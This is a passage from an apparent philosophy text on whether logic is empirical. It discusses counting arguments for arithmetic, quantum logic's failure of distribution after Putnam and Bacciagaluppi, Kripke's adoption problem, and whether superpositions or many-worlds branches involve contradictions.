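Albert Casullo had used a similar example in 1988. In it, careful and repeated counts seem to show that 2 + 2 is not 4, and Casullo suggested that the best response would be to trust the counting and give up the arithmetic. Wilson's answer is better than the general reply, because she shows that we cannot keep one without the other. Suppose we count by making a mark for each object. For two apples we write ||, and for two more we write || next to it. If we count all four in one go, we again make a mark for each apple. The only difference is that we do not pause in the middle, and a pause cannot change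 how many marks we make. If we counted correctly and the apples stayed as they were, the results must match. Wilson suspects that this is harder to see with ordinary numerals, because a "2" next to a "2" looks like 22, which does not show the total.

The same argument works for Wright's bowl. If we count the seven bananas first, the five apples take the numbers eight to twelve. To reach thirteen, somebody must have counted an eighth banana or a sixth apple, or counted some piece twice. We can describe people who always reach thirteen, but if we try to say which number went to which piece of fruit, we always find an extra piece or a mistake.

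Wilson allows that her argument does not answer someone who doubts that we can count at all. It also relies on our seeing that || and || side by side are ||||, and Wright's main question is how we see such things. Seeing five matchsticks in a row as a two and a three convinces us that 2 + 3 = 5 for matchsticks in any arrangement, for bananas, and even for sounds, which cannot be arranged in a row. Wright considers whether we see the essential features of a *type* of pattern, as we see that any capital H has three lines, but he finds that this redescribes the ability without explaining it. We also cannot check the ability, because we have no other way to find out what is true of numbers in all possible circumstances. By contrast, we know that bats locate objects by echoes because we can find the objects in other ways.

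Wittgenstein suggested instead that a simple picture persuades us to adopt a rule, and that from then on we treat every exception as an error. Wright claims only that nobody has shown this view to be wrong. If it is correct, then when we say that 7 + 5 = 12 in every universe, we are refusing to describe any universe in another way.

That would undermine our claim to have discovered something about all universes, but it would not show that there could be a universe where seven and five are thirteen. A sceptic describing such a universe would still have to say which piece of fruit was the thirteenth.

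## Whether quantum mechanics counts against classical logic

Bosons obey ordinary arithmetic, but other parts of quantum mechanics may conflict with classical logic. If they do, a universe with a different logic is possible, because we live in one. In 1936 the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed that statements about quantum systems follow a logic in which the distributive law fails. Three decades later, Hilary Putnam argued that this is the true logic of everything, including everyday objects.

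### Reading a logic off quantum theory

In classical physics, we can represent the state of a system by a point in an abstract space, where the point's coordinates give the position and momentum of every particle. A statement such as "the ball is rising" corresponds to the set of points at which it is true. "And" takes the overlap of two sets, "or" combines them, and "not" takes every point outside a set. These operations obey the distributive law.

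In quantum mechanics, the state is an arrow in an abstract space called a Hilbert space, and only the line along which the arrow points matters. Adding two arrows gives a third, which is also a possible state. Physicists call it a superposition of the first two. Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, starts from statements of the form "the system would pass this test with probability 1". Each corresponds to a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. The statement is true when the system's arrow lies in that subspace. The connectives then work as follows:

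- "p and q" corresponds to the intersection of the two subspaces, meaning the arrows that lie in both.
- "p or q" corresponds to their span, meaning every arrow that we can make by adding an arrow from one to an arrow from the other.
- "Not-p" corresponds to the orthogonal complement, meaning the arrows at right angles to everything in p's subspace.

"And" works as it did in classical physics, but "or" and "not" work differently. Two different lines put together form a cross, which is not a subspace, so no quantum test corresponds to it. For "or", quantum logic instead uses the span of the two lines, which is the whole plane that contains them. The arrows outside a line do not form a subspace either, so "not" uses the arrows at right angles to the line, which do form one.

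### The spin of an electron

Electrons have a property called spin. A physicist who measures it along any axis gets one of two results, "up" or "down". Let p be "the electron is up along x", let q be "it is up along z", and let r be "it is down along z".

We can draw these states on a sheet of paper. (The full theory uses complex numbers, but this example does not need them.) The line for q is horizontal and the line for r is vertical. They are at right angles because an electron that is up along z never gives the result "down" along z. The line for p is the diagonal between them, because

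up along x = (up along z + down along z) / √2.

The probability of each result along z is the square of the number that multiplies its arrow. An electron that is up along x therefore has probability (1/√2)² = 1/2 of giving "up" along z, and the same probability of giving "down".

| Statement | Subspace | Is it true of an electron that is up along x? |
|---|---|---|
| p | the diagonal | yes |
| q or r | the whole sheet | yes |
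| p and (q or r) | the diagonal | yes |
| p and q | the origin only | no |
| p and r | the origin only | no |
| (p and q) or (p and r) | the origin only | no |

The diagonal meets the horizontal line only at the origin, and an arrow of zero length does not represent any state. So "p and q" is never true, and neither is "p and r". The span of these two conjunctions is also just the origin, so "(p and q) or (p and r)" is not true of any electron, while "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to p. Only half of the distributive law fails, since "(p and q) or (p and r)" still implies "p and (q or r)".

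### Which classical laws survive

The law of non-contradiction still holds in both of its senses. No state lies both in a subspace and at right angles to it, so "p and not-p" is never true, and "not-(p and not-p)" is true in every state. Explosion also holds, because no state makes "p and not-p" true.

The law of excluded middle still holds as a formula, since a subspace and its complement together span the whole space, which makes "q or not-q" always true. But when the electron is up along x, neither q nor not-q is true, because its arrow is neither on the horizontal line nor at right angles to it. The principle that at least one of a statement and its negation is true therefore fails. Bacciagaluppi reports that Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron proved in 1963 that this is unavoidable, because where the distributive law fails, there is no way to count every statement as true or false while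 respecting "and", "or" and "not".

Disjunctive syllogism, the step from "p or q" and "not-p" to "q", also fails. Suppose an electron is down along z. In quantum logic, "it is up along z or up along x" is true, because the lines representing those two states span the electron's whole space of spin states. "It is not up along z" is also true, but "it is up along x" is not. The rule fails here because an "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is. Priest's LP rejects the rule for a different reason, that a statement might be both true and false. Penelope Maddy kept the rule even in her rudimentary logic, so if quantum logic is right about electrons, they do not obey even rudimentary logic.

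### Putnam's analogy with geometry

Putnam's paper "Is Logic Empirical?" appeared in 1968. Bacciagaluppi finds three claims in it:

1. Quantum mechanics gives us a reason to revise classical logic, just as general relativity gave us a reason to revise Euclid's geometry.
2. The revision applies everywhere. Quantum logic is the true logic, and our ordinary "and", "or" and "not" have been the quantum ones all along.
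3. Once we recognise this, the paradoxes of quantum mechanics disappear.

Putnam later developed the analogy in *How to Think Quantum-Logically* (1974). People would once have accused a traveller of contradicting himself if he claimed to have gone in a straight line, without ever turning back, and to have visited the same place twice. Putnam pointed out that general relativity allows such a journey. We could still keep Euclidean geometry by redescribing the journey, as Poincaré had suggested for starlight, but we would then have to accept strange forces to explain what we observe. Putnam thought that defenders of classical logic face a similar problem, because they end up with either mysterious forces or an unexplained division between the observer and the system observed.

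Putnam's example is a particle called Oscar. "Oscar has a position" amounts to an "or" statement listing every place Oscar might be, and in quantum logic it is true in every state. So is "Oscar has a momentum". But no state gives Oscar both a particular position and a particular momentum. Putnam therefore accepted that Oscar has a position and that Oscar has a momentum, but rejected the claim that Oscar has some particular position and some particular momentum together. In classical logic, the claim he rejected is equivalent to the conjunction of the two he accepted, by a version of the distributive law.

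He thought this solved a serious problem. On the usual account, measuring an electron's position seems to give it a position it did not have before, and physicists struggle to explain why measurements should differ from other physical processes. If Oscar has a position all along, measuring it only reveals that position.

### Putnam's mistake about "or"

In the spin example, "q or r" is true of an electron that is up along x. Putnam would conclude that the electron has a definite spin along z, either up or down, which a measurement would reveal. Bacciagaluppi points out that this is a mistake, because a quantum "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is. "Q or r" is true because its subspace covers the whole sheet, which doesn't show whether the electron has a definite spin along z.

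If one of q and r were true, that one would be true together with p, so the electron would be either up along x and up along z, or up along x and down along z. This inference is an instance of the distributive law. Putnam therefore needed the classical "or" to get his definite values and the quantum "or" to avoid their consequences.

Putnam could avoid this problem only by changing "and" as well, so that two statements could each be true without their conjunction being true. *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory* (Maudlin 2018) traces this change through Putnam's later papers. In 1981, Putnam restricted "and" to statements that belong to a common "frame", on the grounds that statements from different frames cannot both be useful for prediction. Maudlin replies that being useful for prediction is not the same as being true. We can define a symbol, #, so that "p # q" is true exactly when p is true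 and q is true. This symbol obeys the classical rules for "and", whichever frames p and q come from.

Experiments also provide evidence that measurements do more than reveal existing values. Maudlin describes light passing through polarising filters. No light gets through a horizontal filter followed by a vertical one. If we put a third filter between them, at 45 degrees, an eighth of the original light gets through. Suppose the middle filter simply let through the photons that were already polarised at 45 degrees, without changing them. Those photons would also still be horizontally polarised, having passed the first filter, so the vertical filter would stop them. The middle filter must therefore change the photons.

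Putnam also relied on the two-slit experiment in his 1968 paper. Electrons fired at a barrier with one narrow slit form a blurred patch on a screen behind it. With two slits open, they form bright and dark bands, even if they go through one at a time. Putnam reasoned that each electron goes through slit A or slit B, so by the distributive law we can divide the electrons into two groups, and the result should be an average of the two single-slit patches. The observed bands do not match that average, and Putnam attributed the mismatch to the distributive law.

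But physicists record each single-slit patch while the other slit is closed, and classical logic does not imply that an electron going through slit A behaves the same way when slit B is open. Maudlin remarks that, as far as logic is concerned, the electrons could all turn into rabbits. Putnam also never derived the bands from quantum logic, whereas physicists derived the correct orbit of Mercury from general relativity. By 1994 he had abandoned the proposal.

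### Whether the quantum "or" replaces the ordinary one

Putnam's mistake undermines his third claim, that quantum logic removes the paradoxes, but someone might still defend the first two. Bacciagaluppi credits Michael Dummett, who replied to Putnam in 1976, with two points that apply to any such defence. The first is that introducing a new "or" gives us no reason to give up the old one, so the defender has to show that the new one replaces it. The second is that experiments alone cannot force us to revise logic, because we could always revise some other belief instead, so the case for changing logic has to be partly philosophical.

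Dummett also argued that Putnam's realism counted against his quantum logic. If an electron has a definite spin along every axis, each basic statement about its spin is either true or false. We can then define "and" and "or" by the usual truth tables, and the distributive law follows from them.

Maudlin shows that the two kinds of "or" can easily coexist. If an electron is up along x, "q or r" is true in the quantum sense and untrue in the ordinary sense, and saying both tells us more than saying either alone. If quantum logic amounts to no more than this, it adds useful vocabulary to classical logic without refuting any of it.

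Michael Dickson (2001) tried to show that the ordinary "or" has no place in physics. Suppose A and B are two quantities. In classical physics, we can test "A = 4 or B = 9" by measuring the quantity (A − 4)(B − 9), which is zero exactly when at least one of the two equations is true. In quantum mechanics, when A and B are incompatible, as position and momentum are, this product does not represent anything measurable. Dickson concluded that the ordinary "or" has no empirical significance in such cases, leaving only the quantum "or".

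I don't find this convincing, because a statement can be meaningful even if no single test would verify it. We know which arrows make q true and which make r true, so we also know which arrows make at least one of them true. That is the ordinary meaning of "or", and we need it to explain how the quantum "or" differs.

Dickson and Putnam also have to explain why classical logic works so well in daily life. If our everyday "or" is the quantum one, "the cat is alive or dead" could be true of a cat that was neither. Yet whenever we look, we find the cat either alive or dead. Bacciagaluppi thinks there is a reasonably convincing case for quantum logic in a world where the textbook account of quantum states is strictly true, but that such a world would be so unlike ours that intelligent beings probably could not develop there.

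Bacciagaluppi also describes a universe in which the case for quantum logic would be stronger. Mathematicians have constructed generalisations of quantum mechanics in which some quantities never enter superpositions. For statements about those quantities, a quantum "or" is true only if at least one of its parts is true. If cats and the pointers on measuring instruments had only quantities of this kind, while electrons behaved as they do here, the inhabitants could treat quantum logic as the one true logic and classical logic as a special case that applies to things like cats and pointers. He concludes that there is a possible world in which physics might lead people to revise their logic. Whether our world is one depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and he thinks the many-worlds interpretation offers the best case.

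Even in that universe, the distributive law would still hold for the ordinary "or". A visitor could say that an electron which is up along x is neither up nor down along z, and could safely draw every classical inference from this. The statements that a single test can verify do vary between universes. Bacciagaluppi notes that if all physics were classical, the statements we could test would obey the distributive law. Their failure to obey it in our universe is therefore a contingent fact about what we can test.

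Maudlin goes further. Experience could correct Euclid's geometry because space exists and has a shape, but he thinks nothing physical corresponds to "and" and "or" in this way. Maddy would disagree, because she thinks the world contains situations that combine into compounds. But she need not accept Putnam's argument, because she can say that the quantum world lacks this structure without saying that another logic holds there.

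Ian Rumfitt raised a different objection in 2015, that nobody can justify giving up the distributive law in quantum mechanics without using that law in the justification. *Distribution can be Dropped*, a reply published in 2024, answers that he uses "distribution" in two senses. Its argument follows the philosopher Arthur Fine, who observed in 1972 that the law said to fail in quantum mechanics is not the law that classical logicians accept. This answers the charge of circularity but also weakens the case against classical logic, because if the two laws are different, the failure of one is no evidence against the other.

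### Whether anyone can adopt a logic

Saul Kripke criticised Putnam's proposal in a 1974 lecture, *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024). He argued that we cannot adopt a logic the way we adopt a scientific theory, and that giving up the distributive law would undermine basic patterns of reasoning. *Mind* eventually published the lecture with other papers on the same subject, and the collection led Suárez (2025) to publish his 1992 dissertation, which had drawn related distinctions.

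We can see the second point by reasoning about the electron in the ordinary way:

1. The electron is up along x.
2. It is up along z or down along z.
3. Suppose it is up along z. Then it is up along x and up along z.
4. Suppose instead that it is down along z. Then it is up along x and down along z.
5. So it is either up along both axes, or up along x and down along z.

This is an instance of the distributive law, so someone who rejects the law has to say where the reasoning goes wrong. In quantum logic, the mistake is to use line 1 inside the suppositions in lines 3 and 4. When we consider the cases of a quantum "or" separately, we are not allowed to use the other things we know. We can learn to follow this restriction, but it is hard to see as a discovery about what "or" has always meant.

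Kripke's more general argument is about how we could start using a new logic. We test a scientific hypothesis by deriving its consequences, but as he says in his lecture, "You need logic in order to draw these consequences." His main example is a person who never infers instances from general statements. Told that all ravens are black, this person does not conclude that a particular raven is black. We might tell the person that every general statement implies each of its instances. But this is itself a general statement, so the person would have to infer an instance of it to apply it to ravens.

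Romina Padró calls this the adoption problem and states it as a dilemma, quoted in *Changing Our Logic A Quinean Perspective* (2023). Someone who already infers in accordance with a basic logical principle has no need to adopt it, and someone who does not infer that way cannot adopt it. The argument resembles the regress that Quine, following Lewis Carroll, used against the conventionalists. Kripke used it against Quine's own view that we could revise logic as we revise physics.

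Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think this version of the argument fails because it assumes that people follow a rule by inferring from it what to do. But a tennis player who decides to run to the net after every first serve, and to stay back after every second one, does not need to work out during the match what this policy requires. If we always had to infer what a rule required before we could make an inference, we would need infinitely many inferences to make one.

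They replace it with an argument about understanding. Padró's fictional character Harry has some grasp of the word "all", but has never inferred an instance from a general statement. When we tell him the rule, we have to use "all" or an equivalent. If he understands the word in his old way, he learns nothing new to do from our statement. If his understanding already commits him to the inference, he is only noticing that commitment, and he needs no experiments to justify the inference.

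It is less clear that the adoption problem affects the proposal to give up distribution. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the problem does not arise for every rule of inference, nor for the rules that matter in debates about revising logic. Putnam was mainly asking people to stop making an inference they already made. Someone who understands the distributive law well enough to use it can presumably stop using it, at least when reasoning about electrons.

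Quantum logic is built from arrows, spans and right angles, which belong to ordinary mathematics, and mathematicians prove theorems about them with classical logic. Someone who gave up the distributive law everywhere would therefore have to check whether those proofs still work.

Timothy Williamson makes a similar point against critics of classical logic who hope to keep classical mathematics. When physicists apply a theorem, they replace its variables with terms for physical things, and the critics think classical logic fails for those terms. The critics therefore have to work out how much mathematics they can still use. But in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson accepts that people can change their logic. When he was a student at Oxford, some of his contemporaries came under Dummett's influence and gave up excluded middle. Logicians in that tradition also do without it when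 they reason *about* their logic. Williamson was never tempted to join them, but he thinks they accepted a new theory, much as a physicist might.

In *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, Drozdowska (2024) finds Dummett's and Kripke's objections to Putnam largely valid, but argues that physicists discovered empirically that quantum statements do not obey the distributive law, and that such discoveries can bear on whether a logical law is adequate. This is reasonable if "adequate" means suitable for the statements we can test, but the argument doesn't give a case in which the ordinary "or" leads from truth to untruth.

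Kripke's argument is also less relevant to other universes than to us. Even if nobody could reason without a certain rule, that would be a fact about reasoners, as in the case of the featureless fog, and would not guarantee that the rule holds in every universe.

### Whether a superposition is a contradiction

Quantum logicians keep the law of non-contradiction. In 2013, however, Newton da Costa, a founder of paraconsistent logic, and the philosopher Christian de Ronde proposed that superpositions involve contradictions. An electron that is up along x is in a superposition of up and down along z. Physicists need both terms to predict what it will do, so perhaps both describe something real about it. If so, and if "down" means "not up", the electron is in some sense both up and not up, and we need a paraconsistent logic to reason about it safely.

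The usual example of such a superposition is Erwin Schrödinger's cat, which is shut in a box with a device that releases poison if a radioactive atom decays. If the equations of quantum mechanics apply to the whole box, the atom's superposition spreads to the cat, and the final state is a sum of two terms, one with the cat alive and one with it dead.

Décio Krause and Jonas Arenhart reply that "alive" and "dead" are contraries here, like "black all over" and "white all over" said of a dog, so both can be false. *A logical account of quantum superpositions* (Krause and Arenhart 2018) allows the cat three possible conditions, alive, dead, and superposed, and a superposed cat is neither alive nor dead. A contradiction joins a statement to its negation with "and", whereas a superposition is a sum of arrows, and adding arrows does not make both terms true.

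This is easy to miss because the quantum "not" is stronger than the ordinary one. "Dead" corresponds only to the arrows at right angles to those for "alive". Under the textbook rule, a system has a property only when its arrow lies in the corresponding subspace, so the superposed cat is, in the ordinary sense of "not", both not alive and not dead. Krause and Arenhart add that Schrödinger saw nothing contradictory in the superposed state. He distinguished a blurred photograph from a sharp photograph of clouds and fog.

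Krause and Arenhart also construct a formal logic with a symbol for superposition, in which a superposed system is never in either of the component states. This does not prove them right, because they exclude by definition any valuation that makes a superposition and one of its components true together. Someone who thinks both terms describe the cat would reject that definition and the textbook rule behind it.

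De Ronde rejects the rule. He answers that the contradictions concern potential properties, not actual ones, and that Krause and Arenhart are wrong to treat only actual properties as real. In his view, an electron can have both a power to be up and a power to be down before any measurement. This fits the fact that both terms of a superposition affect what we observe, as in the bands of the two-slit experiment.

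But two such powers do not contradict each other. A coin can land heads on the next toss, and it can land tails, and classical logic allows both statements to be true. To get a contradiction, de Ronde would need an electron that both has and lacks the *same* power, and the usefulness of both terms in a prediction does not show that there is one.

His proposal would also make contradictions very common. Every state, even the definite state of being up along x, is a superposition of other states. If a superposition were enough for a contradiction, an electron that was certain to pass one test would be contradictory merely because we could have chosen a different test. The characters in "Sylvan's Box" wondered whether quantum mechanics might explain a box that was both empty and occupied. But on the textbook rule, a box in a superposition of empty and occupied would be neither definitely empty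 nor definitely occupied, so it would not match the box in the story.

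## Non-contradiction in the many-worlds interpretation

Under the textbook rule, Schrödinger's superposed cat is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. Popular writers on the many-worlds interpretation often say instead that the cat is both alive and dead. If that were literally true, contradictions would be very common in our universe, because a new one would arise whenever a small quantum difference grew into a large one.

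### One equation, many branches

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a quantum state changes. Until somebody makes a measurement, the state changes smoothly, exactly as Schrödinger's equation determines. When somebody makes a measurement, the state jumps at random to one of the possible results, which is called a collapse. Hugh Everett argued in his doctoral thesis of 1955 that the two rules conflict as soon as there is more than one observer. Suppose a physicist measures an electron in a sealed laboratory, while a colleague outside treats the whole laboratory as one quantum system. For the physicist the state has collapsed, but for the colleague it has only changed smoothly. Everett removed collapse from the theory, so that the state always follows Schrödinger's equation, even during a measurement.

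We can see what is left by returning to the electron that is up along x, whose state is an equal sum of "up along z" and "down along z". A detector points up if the electron is up along z and down if it is down, and an observer then looks at the detector. Schrödinger's equation acts on each term of a sum separately, so the final state is

(1/√2)(electron up, detector up, observer sees "up") + (1/√2)(electron down, detector down, observer sees "down").

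Although the wave function has not collapsed, the observer in each term sees one definite result, as we do, rather than both results or a blur.

The terms of a sum can still interfere with one another, as they do in the two-slit experiment. But a detector pointing up scatters light and air differently from one pointing down, and these differences spread so quickly that the two terms practically stop interfering, which physicists call decoherence. Each term then develops as if the other were absent, and these nearly independent histories are the branches.

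*Are there really many worlds in the "Many-worlds interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics?* (Parrochia, 2020) traces the term "worlds" to articles by the physicist Bryce DeWitt in the 1970s. Everett did not call the branches worlds. In 1977 the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond wrote to him that there was only a single quantum world, and that talk of branching came from insisting on a classical picture of it. Everett replied that this seemed "entirely accurate", as far as he had read.

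### Alive in one branch, dead in another

Suppose that decoherence has produced two branches, with the cat alive in branch 1 and dead in branch 2.

| Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The cat is alive in branch 1 | yes |
| The cat is not alive in branch 1 | no |
| In some branch, the cat is alive | yes |
| In some branch, the cat is not alive | yes |
| In no branch is the cat alive | no |
| In some branch, the cat is both alive and not alive | no |

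In the many-worlds interpretation, "in some branch, the cat is alive" and "in some branch, the cat is not alive" are both true, but neither is the negation of the other. The negation of the first is "in no branch is the cat alive", which is false.

Under Aristotle's law, a thing cannot both have and lack the same attribute at the same time *and in the same respect*, and here the branch is the respect. Physicists find the branches by solving Schrödinger's equation, and they can say which detector readings and which witnesses belong to each. Branches were therefore not invented to protect the law, as a critic might suspect.

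After a branch splits, it may be unclear whether there is one cat with two histories or two cats with a shared past. If there are two cats, no single thing is both alive and not alive. If there is one, it is alive in one branch and not in the other, as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. Decoherence is also gradual, so there may be no exact moment when one branch becomes two. Some statements about branches could therefore be neither true nor false, which would be a problem for the law of excluded middle, but this would not make any statement and its negation both true.

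The interpretation also doesn't provide an example of the box in Priest's story, which the two characters find empty and occupied at once. If a real box went into a superposition of empty and occupied and they looked inside, the pair in one branch would see an empty box and the pair in another would see a figurine, so neither pair would see a box that was both empty and occupied.

The conflict looks more serious because people rarely mention branches when they speak. Sudbery (2016), in *Time, chance and quantum theory*, imagines someone who watches the cat continuously. The final state then has one term in which the observer believes the cat is alive, and others in which the observer remembers seeing it die, each at a different time. Each belief fits the facts in its own term, but the beliefs contradict each other. Sudbery concludes that contradictory statements can be true together, "each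 in its own context".

In the many-worlds interpretation, an observer has different experiences in different branches. This is closer to two people in different towns saying "it is raining" and "it is not raining" on the telephone than to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Sudbery distinguishes external truth, which the whole quantum state gives and which includes all of these experiences, from internal truth, which is relative to one experience. Externally, the plus sign between the terms of the state means something like "and". Internally, it means "or", because the observer has one experience and regards the others as things that might have happened but did not. To get a contradiction, we would have to take an internal statement from each of two branches, remove the perspective from both, and join them with the external "and".

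Sudbery also doubts that there are many worlds to count. In quantum theory, we can define a quantity that gives the number of Alices. If it is 1 in each branch, it is also 1 in the sum of the branches, however many there are, so he concludes that there is only one Alice. This does not conflict with 1 + 1 = 2, even though one Alice in each of two branches seems to make one Alice, as with the raindrops. The quantity is the number of Alices somebody could find, and nobody can search two branches at once. If we instead count one Alice for each branch, two branches give two Alices.

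### Accepting both statements but not their conjunction

Someone might accept every statement that is true in at least one branch, without saying which branch. They would accept both "the cat is alive" and "the cat is not alive", but not "the cat is alive and not alive", because it isn't true in any branch. Their logic would be non-adjunctive, meaning that it lacks adjunction, the classical rule that lets us infer "p and q" from the separate premises p and q.

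The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a logic of this kind in 1948. He was thinking of a discussion in which the speakers disagree but each is consistent. If we pool everything they say, we may get both p and not-p, although nobody has asserted "p and not-p". To apply his idea to quantum mechanics, we replace the speakers with branches.

Explosion fails in this logic when its two premises are separate statements. For example, the premises "the cat is alive" and "the cat is not alive" do not entail "the cat is a dog".

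1. p. (True in branch 1.)
2. Not-p. (True in branch 2.)
3. p or q. (True in branch 1, from line 1.)
4. q. (Supposedly from lines 2 and 3, but true in neither branch.)

The last step fails because line 2 and line 3 are true in different branches. Modus ponens fails in the same way if "if p then q" means only "not-p or q", since that conditional is true in branch 2, where the cat is dead, while p is true in branch 1. Jaśkowski restored modus ponens by introducing a different conditional, which amounts to "if anyone asserts p, then q". All classical inferences from a single premise remain valid, because if p is true in some branch, whatever follows from p is true in the same branch.

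The logic of "true in some branch" is paraconsistent, but the law of non-contradiction is as secure in it as in classical logic. The formula "not-(p and not-p)" is true in every branch, and a contradiction is never accepted. In Priest's LP, by contrast, p and not-p can be true together, and so can their conjunction. The only version of the law that seems to fail is that opposite assertions are never both true, and it fails only if we treat "true in some branch" as if it meant "true".

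Krause and Arenhart suggest a non-adjunctive logic for Schrödinger's cat in the many-worlds interpretation, but they are inconsistent about which kind of negation it involves. They distinguish three kinds. A statement and its standard negation always have opposite truth values, contraries can both be false but not both true, and subcontraries can both be true but not both false. They first say that "alive" and "dead" may be subcontraries, since the cat can be alive in one world and dead in another. They then write the pair with their symbol for contraries and say that the two cannot both be true, but in the next sentence they say that they can.

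The confusion disappears once we specify the branches. Within one branch, "the cat is alive" and "the cat is dead" are contraries, meaning they cannot both be true. But "in some branch the cat is alive" and "in some branch the cat is dead" can both be true. If every branch contains a cat that is alive or dead, these two statements cannot both be false, which makes them subcontraries.

Their formal rule also allows too many inferences. It permits a classical inference from any group of premises that is consistent with the conclusion. In Schrödinger's experiment, the cat is alive in the branch where the atom has not decayed and dead in the branch where it has. "The cat is alive" and "the atom has decayed" are each true in some branch, and they do not contradict each other logically. The rule therefore lets us infer "the cat is alive and the atom has decayed", which is true in neither branch.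 Jaśkowski's logic does not allow this inference.

Parrochia compares DeWitt's version of the interpretation with a logic that Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom published in 1980. Rescher and Brandom combine two ordinary worlds in two ways. A "superposed" world contains everything that is the case in either of them, so it can be inconsistent, containing both A and not-A. It does not contain the conjunction "A and not-A", because that is the case in neither ordinary world. A "schematic" world contains only what is the case in both, so it can be incomplete, containing neither A nor not-A. DeWitt reads the quantum plus sign as "and", which Parrochia likens to living in an inconsistent world. He likens the collapse picture to living in an incomplete one.

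But he thinks this logic does not really fit quantum mechanics, because its strange worlds are only combinations of classical ones. Electron spin is a reason to agree with him. "Up along x" is the sum of "up along z" and "down along z", while "down along x" is their difference. Rescher and Brandom's method would combine the same two worlds in both cases and give the same result, yet electrons in these two states give opposite results when we measure them along x. The method is therefore not good enough for electrons. It may be good enough for cats, because after decoherence the difference between plus and minus no longer has any effect that we could detect.

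### Where the classical "or" comes from

The many-worlds interpretation does not threaten the law of non-contradiction, but it may still matter for the distributive law. Putnam's proposal did not explain why classical logic works so well for cats and tables, and Bacciagaluppi asks which theories of quantum mechanics could explain it.

He starts with the imaginary universe in which some quantities never enter superpositions, so that every statement about them is true or false. Suppose the position of a detector's pointer is a quantity of this kind, and the detector has just measured an electron. The following is then true, with the quantum "or":

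(electron up and pointer up) or (electron down and pointer down).

1. It follows that the pointer is up or the pointer is down.
2. Statements about the pointer are always true or false, so one of these is true. Suppose that the pointer is up.
3. Each of these statements about the electron is compatible with each statement about the pointer, so the distributive law holds among them. We can therefore rule out the case where the pointer is down.
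4. So the electron is up and the pointer is up.

Because the pointer is definite, the electron becomes definite too, and people in this universe could reason classically about their experiments without a second, classical "or". Their extra inferences would depend on what the statements were about, not only on their form, so strictly speaking they would not be logical inferences. Physicists use theories with definite quantities of this kind for idealised systems with infinitely many parts, but Bacciagaluppi notes that most people consider it ad hoc to suppose that real measuring instruments are exempt from superposition.

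Whether people in some possible universe might revise their logic is a separate question from whether we should revise ours. Bacciagaluppi thinks the answer to the second question depends on why we never see a cat that is neither alive nor dead.

In the pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and the quantum wave only guides its motion. The wave in Schrödinger's box separates into a part for a living cat and a part for a dead one. The cat's particles are in just one of these parts, so the cat is alive or dead in the ordinary sense of "or". We can use quantum logic to describe the results of tests, but classical logic holds for the particles themselves.

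Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a different theory in 1986. They added random "hits" to Schrödinger's equation, each of which concentrates the wave around one place. Any one particle is rarely hit, but a cat has so many particles that one is hit almost immediately. Because the particles are entangled, a single hit removes either the living part of the wave or the dead part. For an instant, "the cat is alive or dead" may be true only in the quantum sense. It becomes true in the ordinary sense once a hit has selected one alternative, and describing that selection requires the classical "or".

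In Everett's theory, which has neither hidden particle positions nor hits, the quantum "or" is true of the cat, and decoherence separates the two alternatives into different branches. From inside each branch, one alternative is what happened and the other is what might have happened, so the quantum "or" behaves like the ordinary one. Unlike cats in the imaginary universe, Everett's cats are not exempt from superposition, but decoherence has almost the same effect as an exemption.

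| Theory | Why the cat is alive or dead | Can quantum logic explain the everyday "or"? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wave | Its particles are in one part of the wave | No |
| Spontaneous collapse | A random hit removes one part | No |
| Many worlds | Decoherence puts the parts in separate branches | Yes, approximately |

Bacciagaluppi concludes that only the many-worlds interpretation is compatible with a revision of logic, though he does not think it forces one on us. He admits that this will not impress anyone who doubts that we abstracted classical logic from the everyday world. His real disagreement with Maudlin is over whether we did. Maudlin would say that a believer in many worlds can still use the ordinary "or" to describe an electron, and Bacciagaluppi has only shown that such a believer could explain everyday reasoning without it.

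Another objection is that Putnam's argument for quantum logic is incoherent because he must have used classical logic to make it. In the lecture *Quantum logic and 'logical schizophrenia'*, Bacciagaluppi answers that classical reasoning can be acceptable on special subjects without being valid in general. Critics of excluded middle, for example, can still use that law when they reason about finite collections. This answers the charge of incoherence. But the law of non-contradiction also holds in quantum logic, so even the best case for revising logic on the basis of physics would keep that law.

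### Whether the choice is a convention

Eugene Chua, in another essay titled *Is Logic Empirical?*, thinks this comparison undermines the attempt to base logic on facts about the world. Putnam and Maddy hoped such facts would give logic an objectivity that conventions could not. Chua replies that the pilot-wave theory and the many-worlds interpretation predict the same experimental results but support different logics.

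According to Chua, a defender of quantum logic needs three claims:

- Among the statements that physicists can test, there is no general way to define the classical "or".
- The quantum "or" is the best replacement for it.
- The testable statements are all the statements there are about the world.

The third claim is false if particles have hidden positions, and Chua thinks it is true if Everett was right. No experiment could decide between these two theories, so we cannot determine from evidence alone which logic is true. Putnam had allowed scientists to also consider simplicity and agreement with intuition. Chua answers that such standards depend partly on us, and that neither theory is clearly simpler, since one has hidden particles and the other has countless branches.

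This is a good argument against expecting physics to settle the matter quickly, but "convention" is too strong a word. Particles either have definite positions at all times or they do not, and this would not be a matter of choice even if we could not find out. The two theories are also less equivalent than Chua suggests. Bacciagaluppi points out that the pilot-wave theory makes the usual predictions only if the particles are distributed in a particular way, and new ones otherwise. Collapse theories make new predictions too. Parrochia reports that some of them imply a tiny violation of energy conservation, and that experimenters have looked for such effects without finding any and have ruled out some of the models.

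### Degrees of truth for statements about tomorrow

Suppose you are about to measure the electron that is up along x. On the many-worlds interpretation, there will be a branch in which you see "up" and one in which you see "down". Is the statement "I will see 'up'" true?

Sudbery (2014), in *The logic of the future in quantum theory*, answers that it is half true. Nothing in the physics singles out one of the later experiences as the one that *you* will have, so the statement is neither true nor false. He gives it a truth value between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the textbook theory assigns to the result. Statements about the present keep the values 0 and 1. If we write T(p) for the truth value of p, his rules imply that

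T(not-p) = 1 − T(p)

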